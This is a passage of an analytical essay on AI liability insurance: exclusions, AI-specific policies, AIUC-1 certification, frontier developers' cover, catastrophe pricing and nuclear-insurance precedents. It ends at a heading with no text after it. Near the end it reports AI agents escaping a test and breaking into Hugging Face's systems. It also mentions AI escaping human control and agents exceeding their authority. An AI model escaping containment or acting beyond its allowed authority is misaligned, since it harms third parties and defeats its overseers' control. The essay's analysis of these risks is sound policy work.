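The figure doesn't count policies either, although the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, suggests that it does. A filing gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion in one state. If every combination of company, form and state makes a separate record, 16 companies that each filed three forms in 49 states would produce 2,352 records, even if none of them had added an exclusion to a policy. However, the search didn't cover insurers that don't have to file their wording with states, so it may have missed some exclusions.

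Some insurers that can exclude AI don't seem to be in a hurry to do so. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, and a spokesman told the Journal that AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes a "limited rollout" so far. Competition may keep it limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

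Another statistic makes the gap look larger than it is. The Geneva Association, using earlier work by Aon, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS calls the result a map of what insurers don't cover. But a company needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss, and a policy for employment disputes isn't meant to cover a factory fire. A better measure would be how many of the 14 risks no policy covers.

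### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. It evaluates a model before insuring its performance, and CSIS gives the example of a model that screens mortgage applications. Armilla, a Canadian company, also assesses a model before covering it, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing its policies in 2025. Armilla's policies cover losses if the model later performs much worse than it did at the start. A policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

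A trigger like Armilla's compares a system with its own past performance. A chatbot that has been right only 85% of the time since its first day hasn't become worse, so its mistakes wouldn't trigger payment. Such a trigger protects a customer from an unexpected decline, but it gives the insurer more reason to look for a stable model than a safe one. The premium could still reflect how harmful the errors are, if the insurer can estimate that.

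Other policies cover harm more directly. In March 2026 HSB, a division of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses that covers injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI. In one of HSB's examples, a chatbot writes bad instructions for installing an appliance and causes a flood. Starting January 1, 2027, Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the policy will pay when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. It could cover a payment sent to the wrong account and another person's injury claim.

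Cowbell's trigger could encourage customers to take precautions before anything goes wrong. An agent can't exceed its authority unless someone has defined that authority, so a customer who wants a claim to go smoothly has a reason to set spending limits and decide which actions need a person's approval. These precautions are modest, but many businesses could take them at little expense.

The new policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion, read literally, would rule out nearly every large language model. The declared-model condition could delay upgrades, because a business that switched models mid-year might lose its cover until the insurer agreed to the change.

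Conditions like these could let deployers' insurers influence developers. If insurers charged businesses less for using the safer of two models, the developer of the other would lose customers or have to improve. But insurers would have to compare the models, and they can't test some of the most capable ones. Gallagher, an insurance broker, raised this problem when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software flaws.

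CSIS puts the highest limits on specialty AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for most small deployers, but they may not be able to find a suitable policy. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy, on terms filed with state regulators, that restored the coverage contractors lose through exclusions. Yet in a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers aren't purchases, and the Geneva Association is the insurers' own think tank, but the results suggest that there is demand and that deployers' problem with P4 is mainly a lack of supply.

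### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC, where Trout works, ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a published standard it wrote for companies that sell AI agents. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Many call for a document or procedure, such as a record of what the agent did, a named person responsible for it, or a plan for handling a failure. Others call for outside testers to attack the agent, try to get harmful or invented answers out of it, and check whether it misuses its tools. The testers repeat these tests every three months, and an independent auditor reviews the evidence before a company receives a certificate.

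Companies with certificates include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and UiPath, which sells software that automates office work. Neither is a frontier developer, which matters most for the requirements on harm to society, which cover misuse for cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass harm. A company that builds its agent on another firm's model can add filters and monitor its customers, but it can't retrain the model or control its release.

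Public bodies had already identified many of the risks that AIUC's requirements address. AIUC publishes tables that match its requirements to the EU's AI Act, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and the risk management framework of NIST (a US government agency that develops technical standards). It also uses public catalogs of known attacks. NIST's framework covers how to identify, measure and manage risks but sets no pass mark, so AIUC still had to decide which tests to require and how often.

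The insurer QBE relies on public rules more directly. It covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but according to aicentral, customers must show they comply with the Act's governance requirements. Legislators thus define safe conduct, and the insurer gives companies another reason to follow that definition. Neither QBE's policy nor AIUC-1 fits the strong claim, in which government specifies nothing about safety.

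### What frontier developers can buy

Frontier developers have ordinary corporate insurance, but they can't get nearly enough of it to cover the damages they might owe. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest AI companies are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage business, also said too little insurance was available, though he expected that to change. Both men would earn money by arranging more cover, so they have little reason to understate how much they can supply, though they may have more reason to exaggerate how much developers need.

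The best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic was already using its own resources toward its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was about five times OpenAI's reported cover.

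Anthropic has since described the shortage to investors. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that the company filed its registration statement for a public share offering on October 26, 2026. In the passage on insurance, quoted by The National Law Review, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. It also says it may be unable to get some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list every plausible danger in these documents, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, but the warning is consistent with what the brokers and insurers say.

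In theory, there should be too few buyers, because judgment-proof developers have little use for insurance, but Lewin-Smith describes willing buyers and too few sellers. Both could be right about losses of different sizes. A developer could survive a $2 billion judgment but might well want cover for it because the loss would alarm investors. The same developer might have no interest in paying for cover against a $2 trillion judgment.

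Insurance on the scale of OpenAI's reported cover would barely change how careful a developer is, because most of the incentive would still come from liability for uninsured damages. Take the earlier example of a $1 billion accident, in which a $4 million precaution cuts the yearly chance from 2% to 1%, and suppose the developer has $300 million of cover. It would have to pay the other $700 million itself, so the precaution would save it $7 million a year in expected damages, enough to justify taking it even if the premium didn't depend on the developer's conduct. If the premium did reflect its conduct, the developer would save up to $3 million more a year.

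This assumes the developer can pay the $700 million, which Anthropic could. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, although it has committed to spend far more than that on computing. Anthropic would be judgment-proof for accidents costing well over $131.7 billion, and a few hundred million dollars of insurance would make almost no difference. The insurance available to frontier developers therefore mainly covers losses they could pay themselves.

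OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber risks. The money a captive sets aside for claims still belongs to the same corporate group, so the developer keeps its incentive to be careful. But it has no outside underwriter who might find something it missed. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer would have its own reason to investigate, though its stake would be limited to the amount it agrees to pay.

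Even a small policy might reassure people, since it shows that an outsider examined a company and put money at risk. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell policies to the major AI companies partly to provide this reassurance, and often base them on simulations of how likely the AI is to make errors. The amount at risk limits how much an insurer would spend on checking. If an insurer offers $50 million of cover and thinks there is a 2% chance each year of paying all of it, it expects $1 million a year in claims. It might spend a few hundred thousand dollars on testing, but it wouldn't pay for a long investigation of a frontier model.

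### Whether losing cover makes anyone more careful

An exclusion could restrain a business because the business becomes responsible for its own losses and may see the exclusion as a sign that the activity is dangerous. But a business that can't pay for those losses, or never notices the exclusion, may carry on as before.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a design tool gives a builder a 1% chance each year of a collapse that does $2 million of damage. An engineer could check the tool's work for $8,000 a year, halving the chance of collapse and preventing $10,000 of expected damage a year. One builder has $5 million in assets and another has $500,000.

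| Insurance | Builder with $5 million | Builder with $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at a flat premium | No check, victims paid in full | No check, victims paid in full |
| AI excluded | Pays for the check, victims paid in full | No check, victims get at most $500,000 |
| AI covered only with the check | Pays for the check, victims paid in full | Pays for the check, victims paid in full |

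The exclusion makes the richer builder more careful because it ends the moral hazard that silent cover created. The check would save the poorer builder only $2,500 of its own money, so the exclusion doesn't change its precautions and leaves victims worse off. A policy that requires the check is best in both cases. But like the developer with $300 million, the poorer builder wouldn't choose to buy one, because it would pay about $18,000 a year with the policy and an average of $5,000 without it.

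An exclusion can still discourage some AI use. With silent cover, either builder would use the tool if it saved any money. Without cover, the poorer builder would keep using it only if it saved more than $5,000 a year, and the richer one only if it saved more than $18,000. The poorer builder's threshold is lower because it can't pay for the harm.

CSIS believes AI exclusions could have a large effect on AI use. It argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. It cites the 2012 sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Exports collapsed because nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have that insurance. AI deployers rarely face a similar requirement. A customer may ask a builder to prove that it has general liability insurance, but a standard certificate of insurance may not show an AI exclusion.

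Insurers' AI exclusions don't seem to have stopped contractors from using AI. In a ServiceTitan survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders, cited by Rosanes, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Insurers filed their exclusions over roughly the same period. AI use might have grown even faster without the filings, and many contractors may still have cover. Others may have lost it without noticing, since insurers usually attach the exclusion when a policy renews, and small contractors rarely have staff to review policy changes.

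An exclusion is weak evidence of danger. Wording as broad as Berkley's applies equally to careful and careless companies. Insurers are also reacting to lawsuits, and most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders. An insurer might exclude AI because it fears copyright claims, without having any opinion about whether the model could hurt anyone.

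A lack of insurance hasn't stopped frontier developers from raising money. Bloomberg Law reports that investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available, even though the company had told them it might face large uninsured losses. The risk may still have lowered the price they were willing to pay.

The strongest evidence of insurers' influence would be a case in which a developer delayed a release, added a safeguard or changed a test because an insurer insisted. An AIUC-1 certificate isn't enough to show this, because a company that already met the requirements would receive one too. AIUC could help settle the question by publishing what its testers found on their first visit and what companies fixed before the second. The brokers and insurers in the Journal's report say only that insurance could impose guardrails on AI companies.

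Insurers' influence could also make companies less open about safety problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen leading AI companies' voluntary agreement on internal controls. If someone reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's executives if they were later sued over it. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix problems reported to them in writing, but an equally strong reason to limit how many are reported that way.

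## Whether premiums reflect rare and very large losses

OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million in insurance cover for emerging AI risks, and an AI catastrophe could cost thousands of times that. This gap matters for P5, the premise that premiums reflect rare, very large losses.

### A trillion-dollar disaster

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year on precautions (the figures are invented). Society's expected loss would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the precautions are worth five times what they cost.

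If the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would save it only $25 million a year in expected damages, so it wouldn't spend $100 million on it. For an insurer with a policy limit of $2 billion, the precaution would reduce expected claims from $2 million a year to $1 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of about $1 million, or 1% of what the precaution costs.

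The table shows how much each party would save per year if the chance of a disaster fell from 0.1% to 0.05%, for disasters of different sizes. The $16 trillion in the last row is the estimate Weil cites for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

| Damage | Society | Uninsured developer | Insurer with a $2 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
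| $50 billion | $25 million | $25 million | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $25 million | $1 million |
| $16 trillion | $8 billion | $25 million | $1 million |

An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, so a $2 billion accident can cost it as much as a $16 trillion catastrophe. It therefore has good reason to concentrate on the more likely of the two, usually the smaller accident.

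A judgment-proof developer may also release a model that it should keep off the market. If the model earns $200 million a year, the developer will release it, because it expects to pay only $50 million a year in damages. Everyone else bears the rest of the $1 billion expected loss. Trout's fallback argument was that even crude premiums discourage excessive risky activity. In this case, the premium would have to approach $200 million a year to stop the release, but the insurer expects only $2 million a year in claims.

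With these figures, the precaution pays for itself only if whoever owes the damages can pay at least $200 billion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that making developers liable for much more than $200 billion would probably reduce their activity without making them more careful. That claim depends on a guess about what precautions cost. If halving the risk cost $400 million a year, the developer would need to have $800 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth buying.

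The richest companies are less judgment-proof than their cash suggests. Weil argues that damages above a company's liquidation value add no deterrence, but owners who lose a company in bankruptcy lose its full value as a working business. If a company is worth $1 trillion, as Google's parent more than is, halving a 0.1% annual risk of losing it is worth $500 million a year to its owners, and they should be willing to pay $100 million to do so. But this works only if the company's managers believe the 0.1% figure, and it doesn't solve the problem for smaller developers. A large company can also put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, since courts usually don't make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts.

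### Prices that are too low, and prices that are too high

An insurer can also charge too little for the losses it does cover. The insurer with the $2 billion limit needs $2 million a year for expected claims. If it charges half that, it still has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster and a 97% chance of going thirty. The underwriter who set the price will probably have retired before anyone discovers the mistake.

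Competition can make this worse. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and five insurers estimate it at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.18%. Their average is right, but the developer buys from the insurer with the lowest estimate, which charges $400,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $2 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout expects insurers to cut prices to gain a share of the new AI market and collect data on losses. He also expects them to wait to see how many claims arrive before investing much in their own forecasts. He is less worried about financially weak insurers bidding prices down, because they may avoid such an unfamiliar risk.

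Insurers know about the winner's curse and usually charge extra when they are unsure of a risk. Trout asked insurers what they might charge frontier developers for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and they said roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. On a $300 million policy, 6% to 10% would be $18 million to $30 million a year. If that premium covered only expected claims, the insurers would be expecting to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years.

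The first catastrophe policies for AI might well be too expensive rather than too cheap. But P5 also requires the price to fall when the developer reduces the risk. Weil thinks it would, since insurers charge more for systems they find hard to evaluate, and a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to assess. That gives developers a reason to be open with insurers, but not much reason to spend $100 million on a precaution whose effect nobody can measure. Trout also expects that insurers would probably not offer catastrophe cover above about $500 million.

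### One fault and thousands of claims

Insurers of businesses that use AI face a different problem. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing the full amount. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never have more than 130.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and once a century a fault in it hits all of them together. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the bad one. If it collects $150 million a year in premiums, it would need 67 years to save that much.

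The insurer therefore has to keep $10 billion available or pay reinsurers to do so. If investors want $500 million a year for risking that money, each business has to pay $60,000 a year for cover that costs the insurer an average of $10,000 in claims. Many businesses would refuse, and the insurer would probably exclude this kind of failure or set a low limit for it. Careful customers wouldn't get much of a discount, because a business can't fix a fault in someone else's model. It could switch to a less popular model, but that might be less safe in other ways.

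Cyber insurers have survived moderate losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout puts the insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested that premiums hardly changed. He takes this as evidence that insurers had already priced the risk, but adds that they stay profitable partly by excluding or limiting coverage of catastrophic losses. In 2023 one company estimated that the worst cyber disaster in 250 years would cost US insurers $30 billion. In a scenario from the same year, Lloyd's of London estimated that a major attack would cost the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The two estimates describe different events, but they suggest that insurers would bear only a small part of the worst losses.

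### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. According to Trout, they hadn't reacted much to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 9/11 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, including $32.5 billion of insured losses. Insurers then quickly excluded terrorism, or charged much more and offered less cover. The price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

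Trout says that insurers completely failed to foresee a catastrophic attack. American insurers hadn't imagined one on that scale, but they knew that terrorists could destroy expensive buildings, and they had plenty of warning that they should charge something for the risk. A truck bomb had damaged the World Trade Center itself in 1993. In the same year, British insurers and their government set up a reinsurer for terrorism because reinsurers had withdrawn after bombings in London.

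Trout reports that life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19. They had used records of past epidemics to model how many extra customers might die. It also helped that the virus mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance. European solvency rules required insurers to hold capital against a pandemic, so the market was not the only reason they were prepared.

Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did badly during the COVID-19 pandemic because they hadn't expected governments to close businesses for months. Many believed that their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed, so part of the failure was bad drafting. These insurers had foreseen the risk of a pandemic, and American insurers had been able to use a standard virus exclusion since 2006, after the SARS outbreak. But they tried to exclude the risk instead of charging for it, so their premiums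 didn't reflect it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the best precedent for P5, because insurers have covered reactor accidents for almost 70 years. When the industry began, private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per accident. Wood explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that Congress thought the insurers were too cautious. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited a reactor owner's liability to the total of $560 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, says in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that this limit helped attract private investment.

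In return, reactor owners must accept all liability to the public and waive most of their legal defenses after a sufficiently serious accident, according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*. Victims therefore don't have to prove that the owner was careless.

Congress later replaced the government's $500 million with money from the industry. Damages from an accident now come from these sources, in this order:

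| Source | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 participating reactors, after the accident | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | About $750 million |
| Further relief, if Congress approves it | No set amount |

The law requires owners of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they can get on reasonable terms, so insurers largely determine the size of this first layer of cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) raised it from $450 million to $500 million after American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells it, wrote to the agency. The original $60 million, set in 1957, would be more than $600 million at today's prices, so after nearly 70 years and one large set of claims, private insurers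 cover less damage in real terms than they did at the start.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the owners' later payments at up to $158,026,000 per reactor, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that deferring the premiums creates only an illusion of coverage. That seems too harsh, since the owners have a legal duty to pay and most of them are large utilities. Victims could still wait a long time, though. If the money runs out, Congress has to decide what to do, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify where further funds would come from.

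Total cover of about $16 billion is large by insurance standards but far less than the worst accidents can cost. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at about $190 billion.

The arrangement does little to make each owner pay for its own risk. If a reactor causes $16 billion of damage, its owner pays about $166 million per reactor, the same as every other owner. That is about 1% of the damage, and the payments don't depend on how safe each plant was. Owners do have another strong reason to avoid a meltdown, because it would destroy a plant worth billions of dollars. An AI developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid would not have a similar loss to fear, because it would still have the model.

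Sharing the cost gives nuclear plant owners a reason to watch each other. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares advice. A mutual insurer for the industry requires its members to belong to the Institute. When one utility ignored the Institute's warnings, Trout writes, the Institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's top two executives lost their jobs. Premiums played little part in the Institute's power, which Trout attributes to peer pressure, the industry's shared need for public trust and the constant threat of government action.

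### Inspections and ratings

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and gives it a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's own reports and with the Institute's private safety scores. This suggests that insurers can distinguish safer plants from riskier ones, which is encouraging for P3. But the engineers can read the NRC's reports, so the correlation doesn't show that the insurer would have given the same ratings without a regulator.

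We also need to know how much the rating affects the price. In 1981, liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year per reactor. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, attributed this variation mainly to the reactor's size and to how many people and how much property were nearby. Charging for these factors was sensible and may have discouraged utilities from building near cities, but once a plant was running, its owner couldn't change either of them.

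Nobody could run a reactor without a federal license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor set detailed safety requirements and inspected plants throughout the period, so nuclear insurance has never been a test of whether insurance can replace government safety standards. Trout draws on this history to recommend compulsory insurance for AI developers, but says in his 2024 paper that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

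### One serious accident every 400 reactor-years

The best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster comes from the study by Chernick and colleagues. According to Trout, the study found that nuclear premiums implied one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The official estimate, from a 1975 government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was one per 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

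Chernick and colleagues weren't trying to find out who was right. The NRC had hired them to design an insurance pool that would pay for dismantling reactors, and they needed a probability of a serious accident to set its price. They worked backward from existing premiums. In simplified form, their formula was

P = R(1 − N)F / S

where R is the yearly premium, N is the share of it that pays for expenses, F is the share of losses that comes from major accidents, and S is the average cost of a major accident to the insurer. The average liability premium was $380,000. After taking off 30% for expenses and 1% for minor accidents, about $263,000 was left. They assumed that a major accident would cost the insurers between $73 million and $93 million on average, which implies one every 280 to 350 reactor-years. They then looked at property insurance and adjusted for investment income and refunds,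 and settled on about one per 400, with extremes of one per 200 and one per 750.

The 30% for expenses already included 2.5% for profit and contingencies and 7.5% for catastrophes. The researchers assumed there was no other margin for uncertainty. They reasoned that a total loss at one plant would have cost the insurers only about 4% of a year's profits, because foreign reinsurers covered half of it. But they admitted that they couldn't measure any extra charge for risk, and that their probabilities were too high if there was one.

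Wood gives a good reason to suspect an extra charge. The general manager of the nuclear pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. Insurers with a minimum price charge it no matter how unlikely they think an accident is. The policies had a limit of $160 million, so if that minimum still applied in 1981, it would account for $160,000 of the average $380,000 premium.

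Still, a charge for uncertainty would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. Even if it made up half the money for claims, the premiums would imply one accident per 800 reactor-years, 25 times the official rate. Chernick and colleagues calculated that an insurer who believed the official rate would have charged about $12,700 a year, even if every meltdown used up the whole policy.

The two figures also cover different accidents. The official one was for a core meltdown, while the insurers' figure covered any accident that led to a large claim, which could happen with little or no release of radiation. Chernick and colleagues warned that the figures weren't strictly comparable. They offered four explanations for the gap: the official estimate might be biased, it might cover a different set of accidents, the insurers might have a different opinion, or the researchers' own model of premiums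 might be missing something.

The most serious problem for Trout's argument is that the study he presents as evidence that insurers are accurate in advance used premiums from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years, with one accident bad enough to close a reactor permanently. An insurer could have arrived at a figure close to one in 400 just by counting accidents and reactor-years.

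In 1973, before the accident at Three Mile Island, Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used premiums to estimate accident rates for a licensing hearing on the plant. Wood extended Denenberg's method to accidents of different sizes and compared the results with what happened later. By the time Wood wrote, claims from the accident had reached about $25 million.

| Estimate | Accident | Frequency per reactor-year |
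|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | About $25 million in claims | 1 in 1,060 |
| Government study, 1975 | About $25 million in claims | 1 in 33,000 |
| Government study, 1975 | Core meltdown | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums in 1981 | Large insurance claim | About 1 in 400 |

The Three Mile Island accident fits the accident rate implied by the 1973 premiums much better than it fits the government study's rate. At the government's rate, the chance of such an accident in the first 500 reactor-years was only 1.5%. At the rate implied by the premiums, it was about 38%. Wood concluded that the insurers were closer to the truth, though he pointed out that they never stated a probability. They had only accepted a bet that would pay if accidents were rarer than the premiums implied.

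One accident can't settle whether the insurers were right, and the later record suggests they overestimated the risk. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten. Reactors probably became much safer after Three Mile Island, when the NRC tightened its rules and the industry began to police itself, so the insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s. The record shows that in 1973 they were less overconfident than the government, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they can measure a rare risk precisely.

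The 1973 premiums covered damage only up to $95 million. Insurers set no price for covering damage above that, so we can't use premiums to infer how likely they thought the largest accidents were. Wood considered two possible reasons they refused to cover more: they might have thought worse accidents very likely, or thought them unlikely but feared a loss that would take too long to recover.

### Known dangers and unimagined ones

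Trout concludes from cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism that insurers price known dangers well, even when they are unsure how likely or costly these are, and fail badly at dangers they never thought of. The record supports a narrower conclusion, that insurers can make money on known dangers when they limit how much of the damage they cover. For the worst losses from reactors and cyberattacks, they have mostly used limits and exclusions, so premiums never reflected those losses.

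After a loss, it is also easy to classify the danger as known or unimagined in whichever way protects the theory. Terrorism counts as unimagined because insurers hadn't pictured an attack as large as 9/11, but by that standard the next nuclear accident is unimagined too, since nobody has pictured its details. To use the distinction for forecasting, we would have to sort dangers into the two groups before the losses occur.

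Trout replies that governments, markets and businesses missed the same dangers, so the failures show the limits of human foresight rather than a weakness of insurers. This reply is fair but limited. The government's reactor study was further off than the insurers' premiums, and Britain's government hadn't planned for long lockdowns even though it had ranked a flu pandemic among the country's gravest risks for years. These examples give little support to the case for regulation on the grounds that officials foresee disasters better than insurers do.

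A government can be more useful than an insurer even when both overlook the same danger. The insurer charges nothing for a danger it has overlooked, so the customer has no financial reason to prevent it. The government may still have general rules that help, such as a requirement to be able to shut a system down quickly.

AI catastrophe is a known danger in Trout's sense. Researchers have described how AI might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and Anthropic has warned investors of a possible catastrophic incident. By Trout's rule, insurers should price this danger well. But he thinks they will almost certainly exclude catastrophes if they are allowed to. If a law made them include catastrophes in broad policies with low limits, he doubts they would create an institution devoted to the problem. An insider told him to expect a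 working group at best, and at worst an extra task for someone already too busy.

AI risk is also harder to price than the risk from a nuclear reactor. Tran classes nuclear accidents as relatively simple risks, even though their effects last for decades. An insurer knows where a reactor is and roughly who lives near it, and the reactor will be the same next year. Tran argues that people know neither how likely the possible harms from AI are nor how severe they would be. Some AI catastrophes may also start in ways that nobody has imagined, even though the general idea of an AI catastrophe is familiar.

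Weil argues that precautions against insurable losses also make catastrophes less likely. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weakened safeguards and failed containment caused that breach, and he expects them to contribute to the gravest disasters too. In the $1 trillion example, the developer saves $25 million a year from the lower chance of disaster, so the $100 million precaution would be worth buying if it also prevented $75 million a year in smaller losses. Better containment might do that, because escaped agents can cause ordinary, insurable damage. Blocking requests for help with making a pathogen probably wouldn't, because failures there rarely lead to small claims. The developer could therefore go years without a financial reason to improve that safeguard.

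Neither liability nor insurance can put a price on human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay. The same is true of a collapse that destroyed the courts and the banks, even if many people survived. An insurer's expected claims from such an event are zero however likely it is, so a precaution that prevented only this kind of disaster would not lower the premium. The people who run AI companies would lose their own lives or livelihoods along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they have that reason with or without insurance. Some proposals address this gap by charging developers for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, while courts can still make them pay.

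## Proposals to make insurance reach catastrophes, and what government must still decide

Insurers will probably exclude AI catastrophes if they can, and developers have little reason to buy cover for damages they could never pay. A law could require insurers to sell this cover and developers to buy it, but a badly designed law would change little. Trout illustrates this by comparing two possible mandates.

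| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Minimum policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophes | Insurers may exclude them | Insurers must cover the ones the law names |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |

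Trout expects that under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and spend little on preventing losses. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Businesses would understand their coverage better, but frontier development would be about as dangerous as before.

The narrow mandate would require insurance against specific perils, such as critical infrastructure failure, weapons capable of mass harm, and system-wide failures among AI agents. No developer's existing insurance comes close to meeting this requirement.

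### Why price would do little

Even the narrow mandate would do little to encourage safety through the price of insurance. The developer in the earlier example has a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and it could pay at most $50 billion in damages. A $2 billion policy would raise the money available to victims to only $52 billion. If the developer spent $100 million a year to halve the chance of disaster, the insurer's expected claims would fall by only about $1 million a year, which would justify a premium discount of about that amount.

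Insurers would probably charge much more than they expected to pay in claims. They quoted Trout 6% to 10% of the limit for smaller policies, and at those rates the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. If the premium fell in proportion to the risk, halving the risk would save the developer $60 million to $100 million, which would at best just cover the cost of the precaution. But an insurer that charges this much because it can't estimate the risk won't know that a precaution has halved it.

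The mandate therefore has to work mainly by having the insurer inspect developers and set conditions on coverage. The insurer could require the $100 million precaution, as long as the developer couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer. Trout expects the small, specialized market in his design to end up with a single insurer, which would make switching unlikely. That insurer would have $2 billion at stake on each of a few customers, so it couldn't safely wait to learn from claims. He expects it to study how disasters might happen and to fund safety research, and he suggests that the law could also require it to search systematically for new threats.

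The insurer would still have only $2 billion at stake in a $1 trillion disaster, so it would have little reason to argue with its customers about precautions that prevent only the largest accidents.

Insurers might also lobby for laws that reduce their customers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study of the US tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence.

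### A mutual or a compulsory pool

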